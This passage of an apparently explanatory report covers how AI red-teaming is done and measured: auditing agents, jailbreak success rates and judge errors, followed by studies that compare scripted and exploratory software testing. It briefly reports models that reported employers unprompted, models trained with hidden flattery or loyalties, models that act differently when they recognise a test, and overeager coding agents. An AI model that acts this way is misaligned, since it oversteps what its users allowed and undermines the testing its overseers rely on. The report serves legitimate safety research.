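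These methods can rank differently depending on how one measures variety. In *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), a species-based search produced more distinct local clusters, while a competing method spread more widely overall. The paper recommends against measuring variety with a single number.

### Auditing agents that test over many turns

Perez and colleagues mostly tested single replies, but many unwanted behaviours appear only after several turns, or when a model has tools and a task. To look for these behaviours, developers now use auditing agents, which are language models that simulate both the user and the environment through a long conversation.

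Anthropic released a testing tool called Petri in October 2025. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to explore. The auditor plans a scenario, sends messages, makes up tools and their results, and can rewind the conversation to try another path. A judge scores the transcript afterwards. In a pilot, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models and found several that tried to report wrongdoing by a fictional employer without being asked to. By changing one detail of the scenario at a time, Anthropic found that whether a model tried to report depended heavily on how much freedom its instructions gave it. Some models tried to report conduct that was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. In May 2026, Anthropic announced that it had handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that users would see its results as neutral.

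*Value Probes* (Jao and Lampinen, 2026) shows that how an auditor searches the tree of possible conversations matters a good deal. Petri follows one path and backs up when it seems stuck. Jao and Lampinen kept four conversations going at once. At each turn, the auditor proposed two continuations for each conversation, and the program kept four of the resulting eight. They compared the two methods on 18 behaviours and three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model, allowing both the same number of tokens (the word fragments that models process).

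The highest judge score in an audit rose by 0.15 to 0.24, on a scale from 0 to 1, even when the program chose the four survivors at random. Choosing them with a value probe, a simple formula that predicts later judge scores from the target's internal activity, added another 0.06 to 0.10. So most of the gain came from exploring several paths, which any tester can do, while the probe requires access to the target's internals. These scores measure how bad the worst moment of each audit was, not whether the wider search also found more kinds of failure.

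*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested auditing on models with known failures. Each of its 56 models was trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. An investigating agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using chat alone, and in 58.0% using a tool in which a second model wrote a diverse batch of prompts. The same tool without the second model gave no improvement, which suggests that varied prompts help. However, the gains came mostly from models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and they largely disappeared for the models that were hardest to audit.

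Giving the agent Petri's transcripts lowered the overall rate slightly, to 30.9%, but changed what it found. The agent identified a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, and a planted concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64, down from 60. Petri's standard seeds at the time mostly described high-stakes sabotage, which limited how far its search could move from that subject.

Capable models sometimes recognise an artificial test and behave differently, so newer audits use more realistic settings. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) have the auditor continue from the middle of a real coding session. They tested three models for three kinds of overstepping and found that a different model did worst on each, which an average across the three kinds would have hidden.

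### CART: letting each result choose the next test

*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Microsoft Research that combines many of these ideas. One model is the tester, another is the target and a third is the judge. In each round, the program reads its record of past results, picks a risk category and a strategy, and may fetch a known case to build on. The tester then writes an input, the target responds, the judge assesses the response, and the program scores and saves the result.

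The program tries each of its 12 risk categories once, then often uses a rule called Thompson sampling to choose among them. If a category has produced *f* failures in *n* tests, the program draws a random number from a Beta(*f* + 1, *n* − *f* + 1) distribution and tests the category with the highest draw. The draws average 0.50 for an untested category, 0.33 for one with three failures in ten tests, and 0.08 for one with none in ten. The program therefore returns more often to categories where it has found failures, but still sometimes tests the others. In one run of 99 rounds, it found nothing in the first 12 and its first weakness in round 13. After the initial scan, 67% of the tests went to the two weakest categories.

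This could easily produce many copies of one attack, so CART also has a diversity rule. The tester sees short descriptions of the 12 most recent inputs and the five highest-scoring ones, and must change something such as the setting, language or format. An older idea can come back once it drops off that list. Zhang and colleagues didn't run CART without the diversity rule, so it isn't clear how much the rule helps.

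In the most informative experiment, seven models took turns as tester and judge, giving 49 pairings, and the target was always Kimi K2.6. The control had no tester. Instead, the stored cases were replayed unchanged and each judge scored the replies.

| Model | Average failure rate as tester | Average failure rate as judge | Failure rate as judge with no tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.8% | 28.5% | 4.1% |
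| Grok 4.3 | 25.8% | 21.3% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23.3% | 26.7% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 21.1% | 28.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 17.3% | 4.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 13.3% | 24.8% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 12.7% | 28.0% | 4.1% |

In all 49 pairings, the failure rate was higher than the same judge's rate in the control. The gap can't be explained by judges being too quick to report failures, since they found few in the unchanged cases. But the program is designed to return to categories where it has already found failures, which raises the rate. The rates are therefore a poor measure of how often Kimi fails in ordinary use, or of how many failure modes each tester found.

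Zhang and colleagues calculate that the choice of tester accounts for 73.9% of the variation among the pairings, and the choice of judge for 5.6%. The remaining 20.5% reflects particular combinations and chance, which they can't separate because they ran each pairing only once. Much of the tester's share comes from GPT-5.5. When GPT-5.5 is excluded as a tester, the choice of tester accounts for about 40% of the variation and the choice of judge for about 22%. A team choosing models should still start with the tester, but the judge matters more than the 5.6% figure suggests.

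Across the 49 runs, the most productive strategy was to surround a request with misleading or conflicting context. The next most productive were putting the target under pressure to see whether it stayed consistent, and trying variants of an earlier test. Building on known cases was the most common strategy and had only moderate success, but it explored more widely. Early luck may have influenced this ranking, because the program shifts towards categories where a strategy succeeds in the first few rounds.

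## Deciding what counts as a failure

Suppose the assistant replies to one of the airline's test emails by promising a $400 refund. This may not be a failure, because the assistant may never have used the refund tool, the customer in the scenario may have been entitled to the money, or the email may never get the same reply again. Before recording the reply as a finding, the team applies its scoring rule, reruns the test, merges duplicates, grades the severity and works out the cause.

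### From an output to a finding

A scoring rule has to state what evidence establishes that a failure occurred. The airline could count a failure whenever the log contains a refund to someone its policy excludes. A refund that was promised but never issued would then not count as an unauthorised refund, but it would still be another kind of failure, since the customer would be waiting for money that never arrives.

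Rules for judging text are harder to write. One of the loosest counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, applied this rule to eight kinds of jailbreak on three small open models. They also had a language model score whether each reply answered the request specifically and convincingly. Translating requests into less common languages had the highest success rate of the eight under the phrase rule, 96.0%, and the lowest under the language model's scoring, 2.7%. The researchers read 50 replies from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

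A scale with several levels can separate such cases. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, used five levels, from outright refusal to full compliance, and counted partial compliance or worse as harmful. They counted these replies as harmful even if the instructions wouldn't have worked, because they were judging the model's willingness to comply. A team that cares about real damage also has to check whether the instructions work.

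The team then reruns the test, because the assistant's responses and the judge's verdicts can both vary between runs. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that running each prompt once misclassified 7.6% of prompts, and advises at least ten runs for deployment decisions. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) studied variation in the judge and found that success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points when they required ten harmful verdicts out of ten instead of a single one. The drop disappeared when they removed the randomness from the judge's verdicts, so borderline verdicts had caused it.

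Requiring ten flags out of ten is strict, though, because a reply that the judge flags 93% of the time would meet that standard only about half the time. The rule is also wrong for the assistant's own behaviour, since an email that wins a refund once in ten attempts still costs the airline money. The team should keep that email and record its success rate as one in ten.

Thirty emails that hide the same instruction under different greetings are duplicates and should count as one finding with 30 examples. A useful test is whether a single repair would stop them all, although the team can only guess until it tries the repair. Duplicates can also look unalike. In a red-teaming competition, NIST found families of attacks that often worked across scenarios and models, possibly because the models shared weaknesses in how they follow instructions.

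To grade severity, the team has to consider what the user asked for as well as what the system did. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how this works at Scale, a company that sells such testing. Graders first score the request without seeing the response, because a dangerous answer can make an innocent question look malicious, and a harmless answer can make a malicious question look innocent. They then score how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm, by asking what the user would still have to supply. The two scores together give a grade of critical, high or medium. For example, a working vulnerability scanner is a medium finding if the user asked to check their own code, and a critical one if the user named a target.

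Scale's graders score the conversation as a whole, so three partial answers that add up to a working tool are scored the same as providing the tool in one answer. They also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure. Scale has a commercial interest in promoting its method, but the reason for hiding the response from whoever scores the request doesn't depend on that interest.

Finally, the team assigns a failure mode. The improper refund may have two causes: the assistant followed instructions in text it should only have read, and the refund tool didn't check whether the customer was eligible. It makes sense to record both, because fixing the tool would stop improper refunds no matter how the attacker asks for them, while fixing the assistant would also protect its other tools.

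### Flaws measured against the documentation

The second generative AI challenge at DEF CON, in August 2024, set an unusually demanding standard for a finding. Over two days, 495 participants submitted 200 reports on OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), a flaw meant unexpected behaviour outside the model's documented intent and scope. Each report had to show that the problem was significant, provide evidence of it, and identify a conflict with the model card, which described the model's purpose and performance.

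One of the card's statistical claims was that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups, according to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*. A single bad answer did not disprove this, because the claim allowed for some. Suppose a participant asks 20 such questions and the model answers two. A model that refuses exactly 95% would do at least that badly about 26% of the time. If the model answers 20 out of 200, the failure rate is the same, but a model that met the claim would do that badly less than 1% of the time. This is why the organisers asked for hundreds of samples at the top level.

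Many participants were used to security work, where one working exploit is enough, and kept submitting single jailbreaks. The judges responded by paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic flaw. Participants could mass-produce jailbreaks for the $50 prize, so by the end of the first day the judges had stopped accepting them for it. To save time, the judges did quick checks first and fully reviewed only the reports that passed. They sent most reports back at the first stage. Even so, CSET (2024) says the judges worked all weekend to assess the reports by hand.

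Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at CSET, won the prize for the best single submission. He asked the model to summarise laws that didn't exist, and it invented their contents. He first submitted eight prompts, but the judges wanted 20 different ones before they would consider the larger bounty. The organisers then added a warning about professional advice to the model card.

That outcome also exposes a weakness in the definition. The organisers fixed the flaw by changing the documentation, but the model could still invent laws. A developer can reduce its number of flaws by promising less, so flaw counts aren't comparable between developers whose model cards contain different claims. McGregor and colleagues had deliberately made the claims about OLMo too ambitious so that participants would have something to attack.

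### Success within *k* tries

Attack success rates often count a goal as achieved if any of several attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the formula subtracts that from 1. For an attack with a 2% chance per attempt:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
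|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 100 | 87% |

A reported success rate of 87% could therefore describe an attack that nearly always works the first time or one that nearly always fails on any single try. The two need different defences. Blocking an account after five suspicious messages would do little against the first attack, but would cut the second attack's chance of success to about 10% per account.

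Repeating a harmful request can work even without a jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to the model Llama 2. Their language-model judge found no successes when they tried each request once, but found a success for half of the requests when they tried each one 100 times. In an informal check by hand, the share was about 42%.

The formula holds only if the attempts are independent. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a test that made 100 attempts per goal with the same prompt, on a model set to always give its most likely answer. The attempts differed only because of small irregularities in how the computer processed them. The paper recommends checking for this problem by counting the distinct responses.

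The formula also assumes that *p* is the same for every goal, so a team can't put in an average success rate and trust the result. If 100 goals each have a 2% chance of success per attempt, testers should achieve about 87 of them within 100 attempts. If ten goals have a 20% chance and the other 90 have none, the average is still 2%, but testers will never achieve more than ten.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by estimating how *p* varies between goals. In their model, once the number of attempts *N* is large, the share of goals not yet achieved is proportional to *N*^−α, where α depends on how many goals are nearly impossible. If α is 0.4 and half the goals remain after 100 attempts, about 20% will remain after 1,000. Using 100 attempts per goal, their method predicted the success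 rate at 1,000 with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that the exponent grows with the number of attempts instead of staying fixed. If so, predictions far beyond the tested range will underestimate how often attackers succeed.

The number of attempts can change which attack looks best. Feng and colleagues compared two attacks on GPT-4.1 mini, and the one that did worse on a single attempt was ahead by the fifteenth. A useful report therefore gives success rates for several different attempt counts.

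### When most reported failures are false

Suppose the airline's program makes 10,000 attempts, of which 20 produce a real failure. The judge catches 95% of real failures and wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Harmless outputs | 100 | 9,880 | 9,980 |
| Total | 119 | 9,881 | 10,000 |

The judge classifies 99% of the outputs correctly, but 84% of the failures it reports are false. If 2,000 of the attempts had produced real failures, only about 4% of its reports would have been false. The judge's failure reports therefore become less reliable as the system gets safer.

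A judge's false positives are a bigger problem when testers allow many attempts per goal. Even if a goal is impossible, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of outputs has a 63% chance of flagging at least one success in 100 attempts.

Schwinn and colleagues found errors on this scale in practice. People reviewed 6,642 responses that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and rated 5,205 of them, or 78%, harmless. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses.) That share depends on which attacks and models the researchers chose, so it isn't a general error rate. In one comparison, an attack that relied on many attempts had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false reports.

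The usual correction multiplies the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of its reports that are correct. Gao (2026) recommends this in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* and measured a precision of 83.5% for one safety classifier on 596 responses that people had labelled. But precision depends on how common failures are, so a team can't use a precision measured on another dataset. At the airline, the judge reports failures in 1.19% of attempts. Multiplying that by the judge's actual precision there, 16%, gives roughly the true rate of 0.2%, while multiplying by 83.5% gives 1.0%, which is five times too high.

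The airline would do better to have someone read all 119 flagged outputs. That person still wouldn't find the failure the judge missed, which is among the 9,881 outputs that nobody has read. Gao also tested three small general-purpose language models as judges, and they missed far more, between 35% and 94% of the harmful responses.

Overall agreement can hide this problem. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight models sort the same 900 responses into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. The share they labelled as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%, a wider spread than the choice of judge produced on average in CART's pairings. On a second set of 900 responses, one small model agreed with the reference judge 78% of the time without ever using the compliance label, because most of the responses were refusals, which are easy to recognise. Bin Safi recommends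 publishing how often each judge used each label, which requires no extra resources.

Adding more judges isn't a reliable fix either. Schwinn and colleagues found that their judges were nearly unanimous but usually wrong on some kinds of request.

### When two success rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) argues that many published comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions people draw from them. The paper treats a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as the survival rate in a medical trial estimates how other patients would fare. To define that probability, testers have to state what counts as success, what range of goals they care about, the conditions of the attack (including the attacker's resources), and how they combine several attempts into one result.

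Two rates can be meaningfully compared if they meet two conditions. **Conceptual coherence** requires that the underlying probabilities be worth comparing. A trial that compared two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another would fail this condition, however many patients it had. **Measurement validity** requires that each rate accurately measure its underlying probability.

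Their main example of incoherence comes from a 2023 paper that reported a success rate of 89% for its own jailbreak method and 31% for an established one. The new method got 392 attempts per request (eight responses at each of 49 model settings), while the established method got one. A method with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the gap doesn't show that the new method is better.

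Chouldechova and colleagues also tested plain repetition. They sent each of 160 requests from another study to Llama 2 50 times, unaltered, with the randomness of its replies turned up, and got a success rate of 83%. The best jailbreak in that study had scored 88% on the same model, and most of the others had scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so their figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, a new attack that gets 50 attempts should have to beat 50 attempts with the unaltered request.

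A test can be invalid because of the requests it uses. Some of the 160 "harmful" requests were innocuous, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if fulfilled. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence about safety.

It can also fail because the judge makes different errors on different systems. The rate a judge reports is, on average,

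reported rate = *t* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*)

where *a* is the true success rate, *t* is the share of real successes the judge catches, and *f* is the share of harmless outputs it wrongly flags. Suppose attacks truly succeed half the time on two systems. If *t* is 76% and *f* is 16% on the first system, the judge reports 46%. If they are 90% and 30% on the second, it reports 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, yet the second system looks much less safe. Running more tests won't help, because the error isn't due to chance.

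Attack rankings sometimes stay the same despite these problems. Monteuuis and colleagues found that requiring more "harmful" verdicts to count an attack as successful lowered every success rate but didn't change the order of the attacks. But in Nguyen's study, translation attacks ranked first under one judge and last under another. Testers can measure how much the choice of judge affects their results by having several judges score the same saved outputs and checking a sample from each system by hand.

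None of this applies to testing that only looks for examples. The airline needs one verified case to learn that an email can trigger an improper refund. But to claim that its new assistant is safer than the old one, it has to test both with the same goals and number of attempts, and measure the judge's errors separately on each.

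## Structured against exploratory testing in software and security

A fair comparison of testing methods, with many people trying each method on the same system, is easier to run on ordinary software than on a language model. Researchers can plant faults in a program, give it to dozens of testers and record which faults each one finds.

Most experiments of this kind compare scripted testing with exploratory testing, which is a narrower comparison than structured against ad hoc testing. The exploratory testers usually had a list of features to cover, a time limit and a log to fill in, so they had a plan and lacked only the prewritten tests. The experiments therefore measure the value of writing tests in advance, and provide less evidence about the rest of the structure. Some companies organise exploratory testing in a similar way through session-based test management, in which a tester explores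 for a fixed time with a stated mission, then reviews the results with a test lead.

### Three experiments on a text editor

In 2007, Juha Itkonen, Mika Mäntylä and Casper Lassenius published an experiment in which 79 students at Helsinki University of Technology tested jEdit, an open-source text editor. In *Are Test Cases Needed?* (2013), Itkonen and Mäntylä describe it alongside their own replication. In the original experiment, the researchers planted about two dozen defects in each of two groups of features, in addition to jEdit's existing ones. Each student spent 90 minutes testing one group with cases prepared beforehand and 90 minutes exploring the other.

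The students found 7.04 defects on average when exploring and 6.37 when following their scripts. If the methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 9% of the time, so the researchers couldn't conclude that either method found more. The scripted sessions produced about twice as many false reports, which were duplicates, made no sense or described defects that didn't exist.

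Each student had spent about seven hours designing test cases before the sessions, but the researchers left this time out when they compared the two methods' efficiency. In *Defect Detection Efficiency*, on the site DevelopSense, the testing consultant Michael Bolton calls this omission by far the most serious problem with the paper. With design time included, scripted testing took 8.5 hours and exploratory testing took 1.5 hours to find about the same number of defects.

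Bolton promotes exploratory testing, but he thought the study was too weak to count in its favor. He objected that 63 of the 79 students had never tested software before, that the paper mentioned no training in exploratory methods, and that students had no chance to use what they learned in one session to plan another on the same features. The first and third objections hold, but he seems to have been wrong about the training, since Itkonen and Mäntylä later wrote that the students were taught both approaches.

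Bolton also asked what the exploratory testers might have found with another seven hours. The replication suggests they might not have found much more. Itkonen and Mäntylä gave 51 students a few weeks to test a smaller set of features, with no limit on their hours. The students found 5.47 defects on average by exploring and 6.06 with scripts. The difference could again be due to chance, and this time it favored scripts. Students who spent longer running their scripts tended to find more defects (a correlation of 0.45), but when the same students explored, time and defects were almost unrelated (0.03). Weaker testers may have needed more hours to find the same number, though, which would hide a real benefit from extra time.

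In *An experiment on the effectiveness and efficiency of exploratory testing*, Afzal, Ghazi and colleagues (2014) assigned 24 practitioners and 46 students to either exploratory or scripted testing. Everyone had 90 minutes, and the scripted testers had to design their cases, run them and report the results within that time, so the comparison accounted for design work. The exploratory testers found 292 defects in total, and the scripted testers found 64. Practitioners did slightly better than students with both methods, but the gap between methods was large in both groups. Among practitioners, exploratory testing found 120 defects and scripted testing found 31.

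| | 2007 experiment | Replication | Afzal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | 79 students | 51 students | 46 students, 24 practitioners |
| Defects per tester, exploratory | 7.04 | 5.47 | 8.34 |
| Defects per tester, scripted | 6.37 | 6.06 | 1.83 |
| Hours exploring | 1.5 | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| Hours running scripts | 1.5 | 5.4 | 1.5, including design |
| Hours designing scripts | about 7 | 14.1 | included above |

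Exploratory testers also found more of the defects that were harder to trigger. Afzal and colleagues graded each defect by how many inputs or actions a tester had to combine to trigger it. Exploratory testers found 102 defects that required two or more, compared with 13 for scripted testers. The two groups didn't differ significantly in false reports, so the higher rate from scripted testing in the two student experiments may not hold generally.

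Testers' impressions were a poor guide to which method found more defects. In the 2007 experiment, students rated scripts as more useful for finding defects, although they had found slightly fewer with them. In the replication, they leaned towards exploratory testing, although they had found slightly more with scripts.

### Whether design time explains the gap

Design time can account for nearly all of the large difference between Afzal's result and the other two. Design took about 82% of the total time for scripted testing in the 2007 experiment and about 73% in the replication. If Afzal's scripted testers divided their 90 minutes in the same way, they had between 16 and 25 minutes left to run their tests. At the exploratory testers' average rate, they would have found between 1.5 and 2.3 defects in that time, and they actually found 1.83.

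This is only a consistency check, because it uses the division of time from other experiments and assumes that testers find defects at a steady rate. But all three results fit a simple explanation, that testers find defects at about the same rate once they are using the program, whichever method they follow, and that scripted testers start using it much later.

The experiments probably exaggerate how much later scripted testing finds defects. In the replication, the students' grades depended partly on the quality of their written test cases, which gave them a reason to spend longer on the cases than a working tester would. In both student experiments, the exploratory testers had also already spent hours designing tests for other features of the same editor, jEdit, and nearly everyone in the replication ran their scripts before exploring. Whatever they had learned about jEdit helped them explore,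 but the researchers counted those hours only as time spent on scripted testing. This earlier preparation can't explain Afzal's result, because those testers used only one method each and first got access to the program when the session began.

In the replication, students found 1.32 defects per hour while running finished scripts and 1.49 per hour while exploring, a difference within the range of chance. Scripts therefore did not help students find new defects faster, even without counting the time spent writing them. That time is worth spending only if scripts have other benefits. A team can reuse them to check that a repair worked or to compare two versions of a product, and can automate them so that running them takes almost no effort. None of the three experiments measured those benefits.

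The replication also gives some idea of what each method misses. Together, the students found 46 different defects, 40 of them by exploring and 44 with scripts. So they found 38 with both methods, six only with scripts and two only by exploring. Scripted testing found slightly more of the defects but took roughly four times as many hours.

### Two security comparisons with opposite results

Security flaws are harder to find than bugs in a text editor because they often don't show up in ordinary use. Security researchers have compared the same two approaches, which they call systematic and exploratory penetration testing. In systematic testing, testers write test cases to check a list of security requirements, then run them by hand.

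In *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques*, Austin, Holmgreen and Williams (2013) tried systematic testing, exploratory testing and two kinds of automated tool on three electronic health-record systems. Systematic testing found more flaws per hour on all three. Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022), a team that also included Williams, repeated the comparison in *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* on OpenMRS, a much larger medical-records system used by clinics and hospitals in several countries. But they found that exploratory testing was about three times as fast as systematic testing.

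| System | Systematic, flaws per hour | Exploratory, flaws per hour |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEMR (Austin and colleagues) | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Tolven eCHR (Austin and colleagues) | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| PatientOS (Austin and colleagues) | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| OpenMRS (Elder and colleagues) | 0.69 | 2.22 |

The OpenMRS testers were students in a graduate software security course. Half of those who described their background had a year or less of industry experience, and most had done little security work. They wrote and ran systematic tests in teams during the term. At the end, each student explored the system alone for three hours, recording the screen and commenting aloud. The rates in the table are averages over 12 teams, calculated from the students' self-reported hours and findings.

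### Why the results may have flipped

The systematic rate hardly changed between the two studies, from an average of 0.68 flaws per hour over the three earlier systems to 0.69 on OpenMRS. The exploratory rate rose from almost nothing to more than two per hour, so it is mainly this rise that needs explaining.

Design time mattered a great deal in the text-editor experiments but can explain only a little here. Austin and colleagues counted only the hours they spent reviewing potential vulnerabilities, which seems to leave out the time spent writing the 137 test cases they used on each system. Elder and colleagues had their students include planning time. If the earlier study had done the same, its systematic rates would have been lower. Adding 40% to the systematic hours would have reversed the ranking on OpenEMR. Reversing it on PatientOS would have taken nearly eight times the hours, and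 no increase would have reversed it on Tolven, because the exploratory tester found nothing there.

A more likely cause is the small number of exploratory testers in the earlier study. One person explored Tolven for 15 hours, and one person explored PatientOS for 14 hours and found a single flaw. Results from one tester can't separate the method from the person using it. Six people explored OpenEMR for a combined 30 hours. (Elder and colleagues put their total at eight flaws, which would be 0.27 per hour and not the 0.40 they list elsewhere, but either figure is below the systematic rate.)

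Session length also affects the hourly rate. A tester who finds three flaws in the first three hours and then runs out of ideas has a rate of 1.0 per hour if they stop there and 0.2 if they continue to 15 hours. Elder and colleagues observe that the people who explored for longer in the earlier study found no more than their own students did in three hours. In the text-editor replication, time spent exploring was likewise unrelated to defects found. An hourly rate for exploratory testing is therefore hard to interpret without the session length, and short sessions will make the method look more productive than long ones would.

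The OpenMRS students had also spent a term studying the system before they explored it. The instructors told them not to reuse their old tests, but they could still use what they had learned from writing them. This may have helped them find logging flaws. Shortly before the exploratory exercise, the students had to write ten tests of whether OpenMRS kept proper records of users' actions. When exploring, they found nine flaws in logging and monitoring, while the final set of systematic tests found three.

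Finally, OpenMRS had many flaws of one kind. Of the 185 flaws that the students found by exploring, 100 were cross-site scripting flaws, in which an application accepts text containing program code and another user's browser runs it. A student who found one such flaw could try the same attack on other forms. The systematic assignment discouraged this because, in its first part, students could write only one test case for each security requirement and then had to move on.

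By a rough calculation, excluding cross-site scripting shrinks exploratory testing's lead by about three-quarters. This assumes that cross-site scripting made up the same share of the flaws behind the students' hourly rates as it did of the final list. The exploratory rate then drops to about 1.0 flaws per hour, while the systematic rate falls less, to 0.65.

### Flaws per hour and kinds of flaw per hour

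The students submitted 484 reports from their exploratory sessions. The researchers removed mistaken, irreproducible and duplicate reports, and split some that combined several flaws. That left 185 distinct flaws, each of which a developer could fix independently of the others. The 62 students had spent about 186 hours exploring, so as a group they found about one distinct flaw per hour, less than half the rate an average student reported. The systematic rate also overstates how quickly the group found distinct flaws, because different teams often found the same ones.

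The researchers were partly guessing when they judged which flaws were "independently fixable". They had counted three flaws on three pages of OpenMRS as separate until students helping to repair the system traced them all to one shared search function. The 100 cases of cross-site scripting are separate flaws by this rule, but they come from the same kind of mistake. A defender who has to repair every form needs the full list, but one who wants to know which mistakes the developers make learns little from the hundredth case.

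| OpenMRS | Systematic | Exploratory |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct flaws | 37 | 185 |
| More severe flaws | 32 | 165 |
| Flaws other than cross-site scripting | 35 | 85 |
| Risk categories reached, out of nine | 9 | 7 |
| Flaws that no other method found | 11 | 157 |

The totals in the table can't establish which method finds more kinds of flaw per hour, because the two methods didn't get matched effort. In exploratory testing, 62 students each spent three hours. In systematic testing, students and researchers wrote 131 test cases and ran each at least twice. The table does show that the findings were spread differently. The 37 flaws from systematic testing covered all nine categories, while 119 of the 165 more severe flaws from exploratory testing were in a single category, injection, which includes cross-site scripting.

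The categories come from OWASP's list of the ten most critical risks to web applications, one of which was outside the scope of the study. Elder and colleagues conclude that a team wanting to cover the important types of vulnerability may do better with a systematic method. This is plausible because the systematic test cases came from a standard designed to cover many kinds of weakness. But the lead of nine categories to seven depends on a single flaw, found by one systematic test, that belonged to two categories in which exploratory testing found nothing. Without that flaw, both methods would have covered the same seven categories.

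Systematic testing also finds mainly the flaws its checklist covers. In the earlier study, 58 of the 137 test cases for each system concerned logging and auditing, and systematic testing found many flaws there. The standard used for OpenMRS has two basic requirements on logging, and only five of the 131 test cases concerned logging. The same dependence on prior information limits partition testing.

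The figures for unique findings favour exploratory testing more clearly. Only exploratory testing found 157 of the flaws, 85% of its total, while only systematic testing found another 11, 30% of its total. Cross-site scripting and the number of students exploring explain much of the 157, and the 11 include the flaw that accounted for two categories. A team with time for both could explore first and then write test cases for the categories in which it had found little. This would focus the laborious design work on the gaps left by exploring, though neither study tested this order.

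Whether a study counts alerts or distinct flaws can greatly change how automated tools rank. Austin and colleagues found that automated penetration testing, in which a program sends malformed inputs to the application, was the fastest of the four methods on OpenEMR, at 71 vulnerabilities per hour. On OpenMRS it was the slowest, at 0.55 per hour. Elder and colleagues suspect that the earlier study counted each correct alert as a vulnerability. On OpenMRS, the tools produced 787 correct alerts for 23 distinct flaws, or about 34 alerts per flaw. Counting alerts instead of flaws would therefore multiply the method's rate by about 34, enough to move it from last place to first, though differences between tools and systems may also have contributed.

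### What many independent testers add

The exploratory total on OpenMRS came from 62 people who each found a few flaws. The text-editor replication had a similar pattern. With each method, a student tested about half of the features and found five or six of the roughly 23 defects that the whole group found in that half. Together, the students found 40 different defects by exploring and 44 with scripts.

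If each student had a 24% chance of finding each defect, two students exploring the same features would find 42% of the defects and ten would find 94%. About 25 students explored each half, which should have been enough to find everything. They missed six defects that students found with scripts, so some defects must have been much harder to find than average. The first few added testers find many new defects, but later ones mostly report the easy defects again.

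Earlier research suggests that this gain comes from using different people, regardless of their method. Itkonen and Mäntylä cite a review of experiments on testing techniques, which concluded that combining testers finds more faults than combining techniques. Afzal and colleagues cite a 1997 experiment in which pairs and groups of three found more defects than individuals, though all used the same technique. A manager planning a second round of testing may therefore gain more by bringing in a new tester than by asking the first one to switch methods.

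Inexperienced testers can contribute a lot through exploratory testing. Itkonen and Mäntylä describe a company that had two days to decide whether a web publishing system was ready for release. It used 14 testers, mainly future users of the system with two days of training in exploratory testing. They reported about 150 defects, and the company postponed the release. Developers then needed three months to fix the 65 most critical defects. No one tried scripted testing on the same system, so the case can't show which method was better, but the company would hardly have had time to write the scripts.

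Testers who work separately also repeat one another, and scripts don't prevent this. The student teams on OpenMRS wrote more than 390 systematic test cases, of which the researchers kept 86. They rejected some for poor quality, but many were duplicates, because the teams generally chose the easier security concepts. The researchers then wrote 45 more cases for requirements the students hadn't tested. A coordinator could have avoided much of the duplication by dividing the requirements among the teams at the start. A coordinator could also assign areas to exploratory testers without writing their tests.

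Bug bounties deliberately rely on many independent testers. An organisation invites outsiders to look for flaws in its software and pays for valid reports, usually only to the first person who reports each flaw. Elder and colleagues compare their 62 students to the crowd in such a programme. Because duplicate reports usually go unpaid, a bounty can look cheap to the organisation even when the testers' total hours per flaw are high. The organisation still has to check the reports. On OpenMRS, one researcher went through all 484 exploratory reports, a second audited about a hundred of them and a third did further checks. The project's developers then had five more flaws removed from the list.

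## Structured against ad hoc testing of AI systems

Nobody appears to have published a trial that randomly assigned testers to structured or ad hoc testing of an AI system and compared what they found. The available studies vary factors closely related to structure, such as the instructions testers receive or whether they use a program.

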